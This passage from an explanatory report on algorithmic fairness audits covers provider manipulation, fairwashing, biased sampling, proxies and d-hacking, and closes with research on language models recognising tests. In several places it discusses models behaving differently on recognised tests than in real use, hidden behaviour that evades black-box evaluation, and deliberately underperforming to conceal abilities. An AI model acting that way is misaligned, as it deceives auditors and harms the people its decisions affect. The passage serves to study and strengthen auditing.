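In the 400-applicant example, r is 0.70 and Y is 0.50, so γ = 0.10 / 1.30, or about 7.7%. That is 10 of the 130 rejected women, the same ten changes as before. An auditor who allowed a margin of error of 0.05 on the ratio would pass the provider after five changes. More queries can shrink that margin, but they can't raise the required share above 7.7%, which supports the paper's claim that no query budget makes up for the missing second source.

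### Holding the provider to its answers

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a more restrained opponent, a provider that answers truthfully during the audit but may switch to a different model afterwards, perhaps to increase its profits. The new model has to give the same answers on every audited case, since otherwise the auditor could catch the switch by asking again. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model the provider could switch to under this rule has a parity gap close to the auditor's estimate.

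An ordinary random sample doesn't achieve this. Suppose there are 800 women, and the auditor asks about a random 400 of them, of whom the system selects 140. That rate, 35%, is a good estimate for the current model. But the provider could later select all or none of the other 400 without contradicting its answers to the auditor, so the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 17.5% to 67.5%. In Yan and Zhang's own version of this example, the parity gap can also shift by up to one half.

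The auditor can do much better if it knows what sort of model the provider uses. For example, if a tool accepts everyone above some cut-off on a 1,000-point score, about ten questions will locate the cut-off, because each one halves the remaining range. The provider then can't switch to another model of that kind without contradicting its earlier answers. Yan and Zhang generalise this approach. Their auditor keeps track of every model in the declared class that is consistent with the answers so far. It next asks about whichever case minimises the maximum number of questions still needed, and stops when all the remaining models have similar parity gaps.

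They proved that no deterministic strategy needs fewer questions in the worst case. But they also proved that even approximating that number is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, so they offered a faster randomised method with somewhat weaker guarantees.

Manipulation-proofness can require far more questions than ordinary estimation. In another example from the same paper, the model may give any pattern of answers for a group of people. An auditor can estimate the gap to within 0.25 with a fixed number of random questions, however large the group is. To guarantee the same accuracy if the model is later switched, the auditor must ask about at least half of the group.

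### Flexible models weaken this protection

The problem in that last example arises because the model can give any pattern of answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for such models. A parity gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. The audit narrows the range open to the provider by the share of the first group that the auditor asked about plus the share of the second. Asking about 10% of each group therefore leaves a range of 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks. Earlier answers don't help predict later ones, so no strategy beats random sampling.

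The same result holds when the auditor doesn't know what class of model the provider uses, because the auditor then has to allow for every pattern of answers. If 20,000 women and 20,000 men apply to an employer in a year, auditing 200 from each group leaves a range of 1.98, out of a maximum of 2, for the difference between the two groups' selection rates. A provider that promises only to stand by its audited answers therefore guarantees almost nothing about the other applicants.

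Few real models are this flexible, so the researchers also studied a toy model that memorises a limited number of answers and answers no for everyone else. In a population of 1,000, with memory for 500 answers, even the best possible audit set of 300 left a range of about 1. They also proved a minimum on the remaining range for models that can fit any audit set and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. They conclude that random sampling is again unbeatable, but the minimum alone doesn't establish that, because a well-chosen audit set might get closer to it than a random one.

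The experiments covered four common types of model, with 500 settings in all, on three datasets, and the auditor sampled 10% of each dataset. The range open to the provider grew with the model's flexibility, measured by how well the model could fit random labels, and came close to the maximum of 2 on two datasets. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best on new cases were easy to audit, so an honest provider would tend to end up with an auditable model. But a provider that chose the hardest setting to audit usually lost less than 1% in accuracy.

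That last figure compares the most accurate model available under each setting, and the most accurate model isn't the one that cheats, so the figure doesn't show that a provider could hide a large gap with little loss of accuracy. To use the whole range, a provider would have to accept nearly everyone the auditor didn't ask about in one group and reject nearly everyone in the other, which would ruin its accuracy. The experiment does show that a provider can make the auditor's guarantee worthless while losing little accuracy. Hiding a gap of a few points would presumably reduce accuracy much less than hiding a huge one, but the experiment didn't measure this. It also didn't include language models, which are far more flexible than the models it tested, so knowing that a provider uses one narrows the possibilities very little.

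Honest providers also find it hard to keep their old answers unchanged, because they retrain their models. In *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues allowed a few audited answers to change. On the COMPAS data, this saved up to 400 queries when the model was a decision tree but did not help with a linear model, and Yan and Zhang's original method never did substantially better than random sampling. But five permitted changes in a group of 200 can move the parity gap by 0.025, half of what the screening tool had to hide. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) instead accepts updates that leave the audited value itself unchanged, and suggests language models as a future application.

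### When recognition is only partial

The fairwashing proofs assume that the provider recognises every audit case. The minimum number of changes doesn't depend on this assumption, since ten answers have to differ either way. Poor recognition only makes it less certain that the system will reach ten, and even a low recognition rate can be enough. Suppose the system spots each test case independently with a probability of 12%, and approves every woman it spots whom it would otherwise reject. If the audit includes 130 women it would otherwise reject, the system will change about 16 answers on average and will reach ten about 95% of the time.

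The system may also mistake real applicants for test cases and approve them too. If s is the share of test cases it spots and f is the share of real cases it wrongly flags, the audit overstates the women's selection rate by 0.65 × (s − f), because the system would otherwise reject 65% of women. When s is 12% and f is 2%, the overstatement is 6.5 percentage points. When both are 12%, real women benefit as much as the artificial ones, and the audit is accurate on average. Suspecting a test therefore biases the audit only if the system flags test cases and real cases at different rates.

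The single-source argument also still holds, because a list that passes and looks honest is equally uninformative however the provider made it. But such a list is harder to produce when the system recognizes only some of the test cases. If the system recognizes one application but not a near-copy, it may give the two different answers.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) use this inconsistency to recover the truth. Their auditor asks how the system treats a member of one group compared with a member of another, repeats the question with similar people, and takes the most common answer. They assume that each answer is more likely to be true than false, whatever happened earlier in the audit, and that similar questions normally have the same true answer.

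The number of repeats needed rises steeply as false answers become more common. For an audit that would otherwise take 400 questions, with a 5% chance of failure and perfectly similar neighbours, the paper's formula requires 31 repeats per question if one answer in ten is false, and 485 if four in ten are. The two sources of error compound. If 40% of answers are false and 40% of neighbours differ from the original, the combined error rate is 64%, and taking the most common answer no longer works, although each rate separately meets the paper's condition.

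In a simulation on COMPAS with a 40% rate of attempted falsification, the error in their fairness estimate rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of an auditor that tried to reconstruct the whole model rose from zero to 0.074. This is encouraging if the audited system recognises tests unreliably, but it doesn't help much against a provider that recognises every case and picks its targets. Such a provider can falsify the answers for ten women and anyone similar to them every time. Its overall rate of false answers might be very low, but the rate within those neighbourhoods would be 100%, which breaks the assumption.

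### When the provider can't choose its answers freely

A provider might be unable to override individual answers and have to train a separate model for the audit. Godinot and colleagues note that this could require more changes than the minimum, so their lower bound would still be true but would understate the difficulty.

The single-source argument is more vulnerable. If the auditor knows that the provider uses a simple scoring rule, ten overturned rejections may form a pattern that no such rule could produce, and the auditor could detect the lie from the answers alone. The auditor loses this advantage if the provider's model is flexible enough that almost any pattern could be its real output.

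### A model acting alone

The minimum number of changes and the single-source argument both apply even if the model adapts without anyone at the company planning it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can observe an internal mechanism only through its effect on the answers. An engineer's patch and a model's reaction to placeholder text look the same to that auditor if they produce the same list.

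However, a model is unlikely to cheat with as few changes as a provider. The provider sees the whole audit set, counts the results and can stop after ten changes. A model that rates one application at a time, in separate sessions, has no running total. If it spotted half of the test cases and approved every woman among them whom it would otherwise reject, it would select about 135 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men. The gap would be 0.175 in the women's favour, and the tool would fail the audit. A model could pass without counting if it switched to a generally fairer standard whenever it detected a test. But that could change many more answers than the minimum, so anyone who knew how the model treats real applicants would find the difference more easily.

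A model also can't replace itself after the audit, as Yan and Zhang's provider can. It doesn't need to if it already behaves one way on recognisable tests and another way elsewhere. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models of this kind. Suppose the hidden behaviour appears in a share t of test cases and a larger share δ of real ones, and L is the difference it makes to the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who draws m random test cases then has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least:

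(δL / 4) × (1 − t)^m

If the hidden behaviour never appears in tests, t is zero and no number of tests lowers this minimum error. Even rare appearances lower it. With 200 test cases, 82% of the minimum remains if the behaviour appears in one test case per thousand, and 13% if it appears in one per hundred.

These percentages are too optimistic for hiring audits. The formula assumes that a safe model and an unsafe one never give the same output in a case where the hidden behaviour appears, so a single leaked case would be enough to distinguish them. In a hiring audit, one rejected woman isn't enough to show that a tool is unfair, because fair tools reject women too. Srivastava also considers a weaker version of this assumption. The theorem shows that such models are possible, not that any existing model is one. One of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car tested on a dataset with very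 little snow, involves no deception.

This limit on random testing applies when the system can detect a difference between test cases and real ones. An auditor who could send applications identical to real ones would avoid this limit if the system saw only the applications. But a provider runs the servers, so it can attach a secret marker to real traffic or note which requests came from the auditor. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient tester without the secret has almost no chance of telling such a system from a safe one. A model acting alone can use only cues in its input, such as the placeholders and the unusually tidy résumés. If the auditor removes those cues, the model can no longer recognise the test, but the provider still can.

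## Experiments on passing an audit through proxies, chosen samples and model selection

A provider can mislead an auditor without giving any false answers. It can explain away a disparity with a factor that looks neutral, hand over a favorable selection of genuine records, or release whichever version of its model scored best. In most of these cases, checking the audited decisions one by one would find nothing wrong, because each decision is real.

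### Why a raw impact ratio catches proxies

Suppose the screening tool in the 400-applicant example isn't given applicants' sex. It uses only whether an applicant has an unbroken employment record, and it selects 60% of applicants with one and 10% of those without. Of the 200 men, 160 have unbroken records, compared with 100 of the 200 women.

| Employment record | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
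|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 96 of 160 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Broken | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |

The raw ratio of 0.70 shows the disparity because it depends only on who belongs to which group and who got through. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which inputs the tool used or whether anyone at the company meant employment breaks to stand in for sex.

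Reading the tool's rules would be a less reliable way to find the problem. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that where a proxy exists, one can write two decision processes that always agree, one of which is biased by the paper's definition. For example, if only women belong to a certain sports league, "reject members of the league" and "reject women who are members of the league" exclude the same people, but only the second rule mentions sex. The paper also proves that no variable counts as a proxy unless the background knowledge mentions the protected trait, so an auditor who has the rules but knows nothing about how the groups differ can't find the proxies.

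Language models can respond to much subtler cues than a gap in employment. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. They worded the questions identically for everyone and designed them so that the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. Two open models, Llama3 and Qwen3, answered with a yes, a no or a salary.

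In some subject areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5% of them. The differences were often small and didn't always favour the same group. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, but Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest salary gap was just over $400.

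The study doesn't establish that the models worked out people's identity from style alone. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so the groups may have discussed different things. The vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa, so race is hard to separate from region. As with other proxies, the difference would affect an impact ratio but not a correspondence test that only swaps names, whatever its cause.

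### Defending the proxy as job-related

An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can argue that people with unbroken records do the job better, which is a legitimate defence under disparate-impact law if it is true. But the tool's selections make the claim hard to check. It selected 156 people with unbroken records and only 14 with breaks, so even if the employer hires all of them and follows their performance for years, the comparison will include only 14 people with breaks. Those 14 may also be unusual, since the rule excluded nine in ten people with breaks.

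*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) finds no clear legal test for when a decision-maker may use a proxy. One of Fagan's examples is a university that ignores race but considers ZIP code, high school and parents' income in order to admit a racially diverse class, so the issue affects both sides of the affirmative action debate. Fagan proposes comparing the available decision tools and preferring the one whose inputs have the weakest total power to stand in for the protected trait. Under any comparative test, a company can look good next to poor alternatives, so someone outside the company has to propose some of them.

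### Controlling for the proxy

The employer may instead ask the auditor to compare only people with similar employment records. Auditors call this controlling for a "legitimate" factor, and it is often reasonable. In the example, it turns a ratio of 0.70 into two ratios of 1.0, so the audit no longer shows a disparity.

Whether that is proper depends on how well the record predicts performance. If 60% of applicants with unbroken records would do the job well and only 10% of the others would, the tool's selection rates match the applicants' prospects. In that case, the raw ratio reflects a real difference in the applicant pool, and comparing people with similar records is a fairer check on the tool.

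Suppose the true figures are 50% and 30%. A tool that selected at those rates would pick 92 men and 80 women, for a raw ratio of 0.87. The actual tool's raw ratio is only 0.70 because it penalises a break far more heavily than the job justifies. Both tools have a controlled ratio of 1.0. So would a tool that selected everyone with an unbroken record and nobody else, although its raw ratio would be 0.625. Equal treatment within each category shows that a tool applies the same rule to men and women, but not that the rule or its weights are justified.

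The control hides even more if breaks are unrelated to performance. Many women have a break because they had children, so holding the employment record fixed removes the difference that put them at a disadvantage. An auditor should therefore publish the raw ratio next to the controlled one, and accept a control only with evidence, preferably from outside the company, that the factor predicts performance and by how much.

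In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analysed real car-insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers across 923 ZIP codes. All the quotes were for the same standard driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The average premium was $482 a year in the 104 ZIP codes where most residents were not White, compared with $356 elsewhere. After controlling for average insurance losses in each area and for whether it was in Chicago, they still found a gap of $34 to $158 at every insurer.

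Both controls are debatable. The insurance industry objected that average losses are a poor measure of each company's own risk, which would make the remaining gap unreliable. If the Chicago control removes price differences unrelated to risk, the remaining gap is too small. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer.

They also ran a test for proxies. The auditor first uses regression to estimate how much a suspected proxy and each legitimate factor contribute to the price, then repeats the calculation with the protected trait included. If the proxy's estimated contribution changes, the first estimate had included some of the trait's influence.

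The usual formula for the uncertainty in that change flagged none of the 34 insurers. It greatly overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant at all 34 insurers, and at 16 it also exceeded the researchers' threshold of 10%. (One passage in the paper instead says that 17 became significant.) An insurer could have passed the standard test without trying to deceive anyone, because the auditor used the usual formula.

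Even with the corrected formula, the hiring tool in the example would pass this test. An unbroken record raises the chance of selection by 50 percentage points, and adding sex to the regression doesn't change that figure, because the tool treats men and women with the same record identically. The test can't catch a tool that relies entirely on a proxy the auditor included, though it can catch one that also uses information the auditor left out. A regression with job performance as the outcome would be more useful here. If the apparent effect of breaks on performance shrank once the auditor added sex, breaks had been predicting performance partly by standing in for sex.

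Huang and Hooker's main safeguard is for the auditor to write down the legitimate factors, the tolerance and the statistical method before anyone looks at the data, taking the factors from regulatory guidance where possible. This would stop a company from trying different controls until the gap disappears, but not from lobbying beforehand for a favourable list of factors.

### When the auditor has to guess people's groups

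Auditors need to know who belongs to which group to calculate even the raw ratio, and they often don't. US lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to collect applicants' race except for mortgages. Auditors commonly estimate race from a person's surname and address, and sometimes their first name, using census figures on how common each name is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each area.

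Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked these guesses against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. It labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

Such errors make the groups look more alike, because each labelled group contains members of the other. Suppose an employer selects 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, and the labelling errors are unrelated to selection. With the North Carolina error rates, and ignoring other groups, the auditor would measure selection rates of about 48% and 38%. The measured parity gap would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, and the measured ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. Mislabelling alone would hide about as much of the disparity as ten false answers did in the 400-applicant example.

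In practice, the errors can also exaggerate a disparity. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the auditor's guesses of race increased it to $3.42. This is probably because the method and the insurers both use location. A White person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black and also pays the area's higher premium, while a Black person in a mostly White area is more likely to be labelled White. With controls for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the guesses still overstated the gap, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

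These errors can occur without intent, but a company that knows the auditor's method could exploit them. It could favour applicants whose names and addresses lead the auditor to label them Black, which would not help the one-third of Black applicants whom the auditor counts as White. It could also argue for a cut-off that suits it for how sure the auditor must be before assigning a label. Xin and colleagues report from earlier research that measured disparities are very sensitive to this cut-off.

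One remedy is to use the probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on census records of 30,162 people, with their group labels hidden. For the group comparison that the data could measure best, it estimated a disparity of 0.034, close to the 0.028 calculated from the real labels. But the standard error was 0.017, and the data contained much less information about the other comparisons. Other researchers, whose work Xin and colleagues review, recommend reporting the full range of disparities consistent with the guesses about group membership. This is more honest, but the range may be too wide to support a verdict.

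The auditor also needs to know how often its guesses are wrong, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this error rate must not come from the company. Their auditor compares the company's answers with an independent source and guesses gender from names, correctly 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would show mismatches in about 5.8% of cases. If the company falsifies 7.7% of the answers, the share needed in the 400-applicant example, mismatches rise to about 12.6%. An auditor would normally notice this increase, but not if the company has persuaded it that name-guessing fails 12.6% of the time. The researchers recommend measuring the error rate from censuses, surveys or journalistic investigations.

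### Choosing which records the auditor sees

An employer can also raise its ratio by leaving records out. If it omits 25 of the 130 rejected women in the 400-applicant example, the 70 selected women make up 40% of the remaining 175, and the ratio rises to 0.80. This takes more changes than the ten needed when falsifying answers, but every remaining record is genuine.

Careless omissions can expose the employer. If most of the missing women had employment breaks, the sample would contain suspiciously few breaks. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents an algorithm designed to avoid such traces. The company first decides how many approved and rejected people from each group to include, so that the approval rates come out nearly equal. The algorithm then picks individuals so that the sample stays as similar as possible to the full data. It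 measures similarity by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, in total, the records in one dataset would have to shift to match the other.

In a simulation, a lender approved anyone in the favoured group with an income above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but required 0.5 from everyone else. This produced a gap of 0.20 between the groups' approval rates. The algorithm then chose 200 of 1,000 decisions to publish, with a gap below 0.10. The auditor had incomes for 200 other people from the same population and knew that income was the only factor in the decisions besides group membership. When the published sample matched the lender's true overall approval rate of 60%, the auditor's tests flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than they would flag an honest sample. The researchers had similar success choosing 2,000 of 4,000 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data and 2,000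 of 20,000 people from a census dataset.

Having no decisions for the comparison group seriously handicapped that auditor. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, considered a supervisor who can obtain the company's full dataset, including decisions, and check whether the company's sample is representative. The company knows which seven statistical tests the supervisor will use and keeps drawing samples until one passes them all. Some of the sampling methods the researchers tried select genuine records, while others alter people's characteristics, group labels or decisions. The table gives the highest impact ratio that any method achieved while passing all seven tests.

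| What the model predicts | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult dataset) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank-account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

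The company could reach the four-fifths threshold on three of the seven datasets. Two of these started fairly close to it. In the third, on bank-account fraud, only about 1% of cases had a positive outcome, so changing a handful of records was enough. On the other four there was little scope for deception, and doubling the sample always reduced it. Methods that altered people's characteristics were easier to catch than methods that selected or matched existing records.

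Each test also wrongly rejects about 5% of the samples that honest companies submit. If the tests were independent, about 30% of these samples would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but a regulator still can't treat one failed test as proof of fraud.

A supervisor who has the full dataset doesn't need to test the sample, because they can calculate the impact ratio directly from all the decisions. The experiment is therefore most relevant to supervisors who routinely check samples and open the full records only if something looks wrong. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples, several different tests and, above all, not letting the company choose the records. If the auditor draws the sample at random from a complete list, neither algorithm can be used, but it is difficult to verify from outside that the list is complete.

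Both algorithms require intent, since somebody has to search for a sample that hides the disparity. A similar distortion can arise unintentionally, for example if women are over-represented among rejected applicants and an employer deletes those applicants' files sooner than others. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that publishing a fairness score isn't enough and that an outside body has to certify it.

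### Offering a misleading explanation

Companies may also explain their decisions, and more than one explanation usually fits. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that belonging to a different group would have changed the decision, or it could conceal the discrimination by saying that doubling their income would have changed it.

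Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated this kind of choice in *Fairwashing*. They trained one complex model on census data to predict high incomes and another on Florida criminal records to predict reoffending. Their algorithm, LaundryML, then generated short lists of if-then rules that imitated each model but had a smaller parity gap. On the income data, the best list matched 91% of the model's decisions and reduced the gap from 0.13 to 0.058 among the people who might demand an explanation. On the criminal records, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list matched only 75% of the model's decisions, so an auditor who compared the two would have good reason to distrust the list.

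Explaining single decisions was easier. For each of 2,634 rejected women in the income data, the algorithm found a list of rules that reproduced her rejection and showed no gap among similar people. An applicant who sees only her own explanation can't tell that the company picked it from dozens of candidate lists.

A misleading explanation doesn't change an impact ratio calculated from real decisions, because it doesn't change who gets the loan. But it can mislead an auditor who studies the explanation instead of the decisions, or who uses it to choose which factors to control for. In the employment example, a company could truthfully explain every rejection by the applicant's employment record and then propose that record as the legitimate factor to control for.

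*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later found that such explanations also work for people they were not designed for, and even for other models. That makes them hard to detect by collecting more cases. The researchers propose calculating the range of unfairness across all explanations that closely imitate a model. If the range is wide, the company's chosen explanation is weak evidence of fairness. LaundryML deliberately searches for flattering explanations, but ordinary software could produce one by accident if it is built to favor short rules and drops sex because a correlated factor predicts the model's decisions nearly as well.

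### Picking the model that happens to pass

A developer who keeps the best-scoring of several models can overstate its fairness without concealing anything, as in the earlier example of ten versions of a tool. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names this problem after p-hacking, the practice of analyzing data in different ways until a result is statistically significant.

The researchers trained four common types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software designed to reduce the gap between men and women. They did this ten times, each time with a different random split of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1%, while the other three had gaps of 9.0% to 10.6%. But in one of the ten splits, logistic regression had a gap of only 6.7%, the smallest of the four. The models were similarly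 accurate, averaging between 92% and 94%, so a developer who saw only that split would have had no obvious reason to prefer another model.

On a German credit dataset, the same type of model had an average gap of 9.2% but a gap of 0.8% in its best division. This example is weaker because the average gaps of the four types were nearly the same, and the favoured model was less accurate than two of the others in that division. Judging by the reported accuracies, there were also probably only about 200 test cases, so large differences could arise by chance.

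Changing the population can have a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgages in Boston's Suffolk County, a random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0%. In a more rural part of the region, its gap was 5.9% and another type of model was fairer. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. A developer who tested only in the city might honestly report a small gap and then discriminate elsewhere. A less honest developer could report the same numbers after choosing the city because the results were better there. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need the record of what else the developer had tried.

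Black and colleagues therefore recommend that developers record every analysis and commit to a testing method in advance. Developers should also test each model on many divisions of the data, as they already do for accuracy, and report the uncertainty. Regulators could run their own tests on people whose data the developer hasn't seen, and replace those test cases regularly, since developers can eventually tune their models even to hidden data. Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not just chance, and the researchers argue that a company claiming to be fair should have to meet a comparable standard.

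Huang and Hooker offer a way to apply that standard. Under their rule, a system passes only if the whole confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, lies within the tolerance. If the interval is too wide, the verdict is "insufficient information". Suppose an audit of 200 men and 200 women finds that the tool selected 100 of the men. Selecting 80 women would no longer be enough to pass, and with a 90% interval the tool would have to select at least 95.

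This nearly eliminates passes by chance. A tool with a true ratio of 0.70 would have about a 0.5% chance of passing, instead of one in eight. If a developer chose among ten independent versions of it, the chance that at least one passed would be about 5%, instead of three in four. But a perfectly fair tool that selects half of each group would pass only about 40% of the time, because 400 cases are too few to demonstrate fairness this precisely. With 800 men and 800 women, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

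## Experiments on whether language models recognise tests

A tight confidence interval protects an auditor from a lucky score, but not from a model that rates test cases differently from real ones. Research on evaluation awareness often conflates four claims: that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, that its internal activity reflects the distinction, that it mentions the distinction unprompted, and that the distinction changes its behaviour. The evidence on behaviour matters most for audits and is also the most mixed.

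### Telling tests from real use when asked

Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. The top score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model working as an agent, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

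These scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). The AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Li and colleagues prefer the AUROC because asking "is this a test?" may lead a model to rate every conversation as more likely to be a test. An equal rise in all the ratings doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change the AUROC. The AUROC is still biased, though, if the question raises the ratings of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests.

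The earlier calculation about partial recognition depended on the share of test cases a system spots minus the share of real cases it wrongly flags. At the cut-off that maximises this difference, it is at least the AUROC minus 0.5, which is its average over all false-alarm rates. The screening tool in the 400-applicant example had to overstate the women's selection rate by 5 percentage points, which takes a difference of about 0.08 if it approves every woman it flags. An AUROC of 0.58 would therefore be enough. Real job applications may be harder to sort than these transcripts, but 0.58 is well below the 0.83 achieved on them.

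Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether someone was going to use the output or score it. The transcript's rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the three big companies' model families, so their successors probably do better.

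The rankings are less solid than the overall finding. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings, because every model they tested tended to rate conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most genuine. Questions that worked well on one model could also work badly on another, lowering AUROC by up to 0.08. Models also interpreted the same cue differently. One transcript asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the request as a practical business task, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too.

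The method also relies on honest answers. A model could hide its ability by deliberately sorting badly, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested for this.

Smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download, are much weaker at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat transcripts from Needham's collection. Only 24 did significantly better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for the human readers in the original study. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 to its score. Making it ten times larger added only about 0.07, and letting it reason at length before answering produced no reliable improvement.

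### Signals inside the model

Asking a model about tests may introduce the idea that it is being tested, so some researchers look at its internal activity instead. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights set so that the sum is high for one kind of text and low for another.

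In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B. They made their preferred probe from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was being evaluated and were identical except that one ended in "yes" and the other in "no". Subtracting the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations point in that direction.

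This probe separated labelled test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so the probe was picking up more than length or special characters. The researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same labelled prompts, which probably inflates the probe's score slightly.

They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts that safety researchers use to study deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those about role-playing. The figure was 37% for the fourth collection, whose entries are short and resemble real situations. A discrimination auditor would want to know what those entries have in common, since a well-disguised test case should look like them.

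In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar signal in six open models from four families. They built the probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts and tested it on real user conversations and on prompts from an honesty benchmark. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, though it did worse than chance at some layers. The Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training, had the signal before they were trained to act as assistants. It strengthened after the first round of that training and then changed little.

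### Is it the test, or the format?

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, with lettered options and a fixed template, and real users rarely write that way. A model or a probe could therefore distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages accurately by their layout, without representing anything about being tested.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real-use prompts in benchmark format. A standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format rather than the tone.

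Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to put the same question to the models themselves. The 5,733 prompts cover all four combinations of benchmark or casual format with test or real-use content. On these prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, no better than guessing. For these small models at least, much of the measured awareness was sensitivity to format. Nobody has published the same comparison for the largest commercial models in these studies, and their higher scores could also partly reflect sensitivity to format.

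Two results suggest that probes can detect more than a prompt's format. Devbunova trained a second probe on pairs that separated format from context, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted real-use prompts while recognising every casually worded test. So the model did carry information about context, but the standard probe had relied on format, the easier cue. Nayan and colleagues found that probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on paraphrased test prompts, even though the Gemma model's own accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%. I put less weight on that result, because a paraphrase keeps the subject matter and the probe may partly be detecting the topic.

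Format sensitivity can distort an audit whether or not it counts as "awareness", but it is easier to correct for than awareness of being tested, because the auditor can copy the format of real applications. If a hiring tool puts every résumé in the same rigid template, the model may react the same way in ordinary use, and the audit would then be roughly right.

### Mentioning the test unprompted

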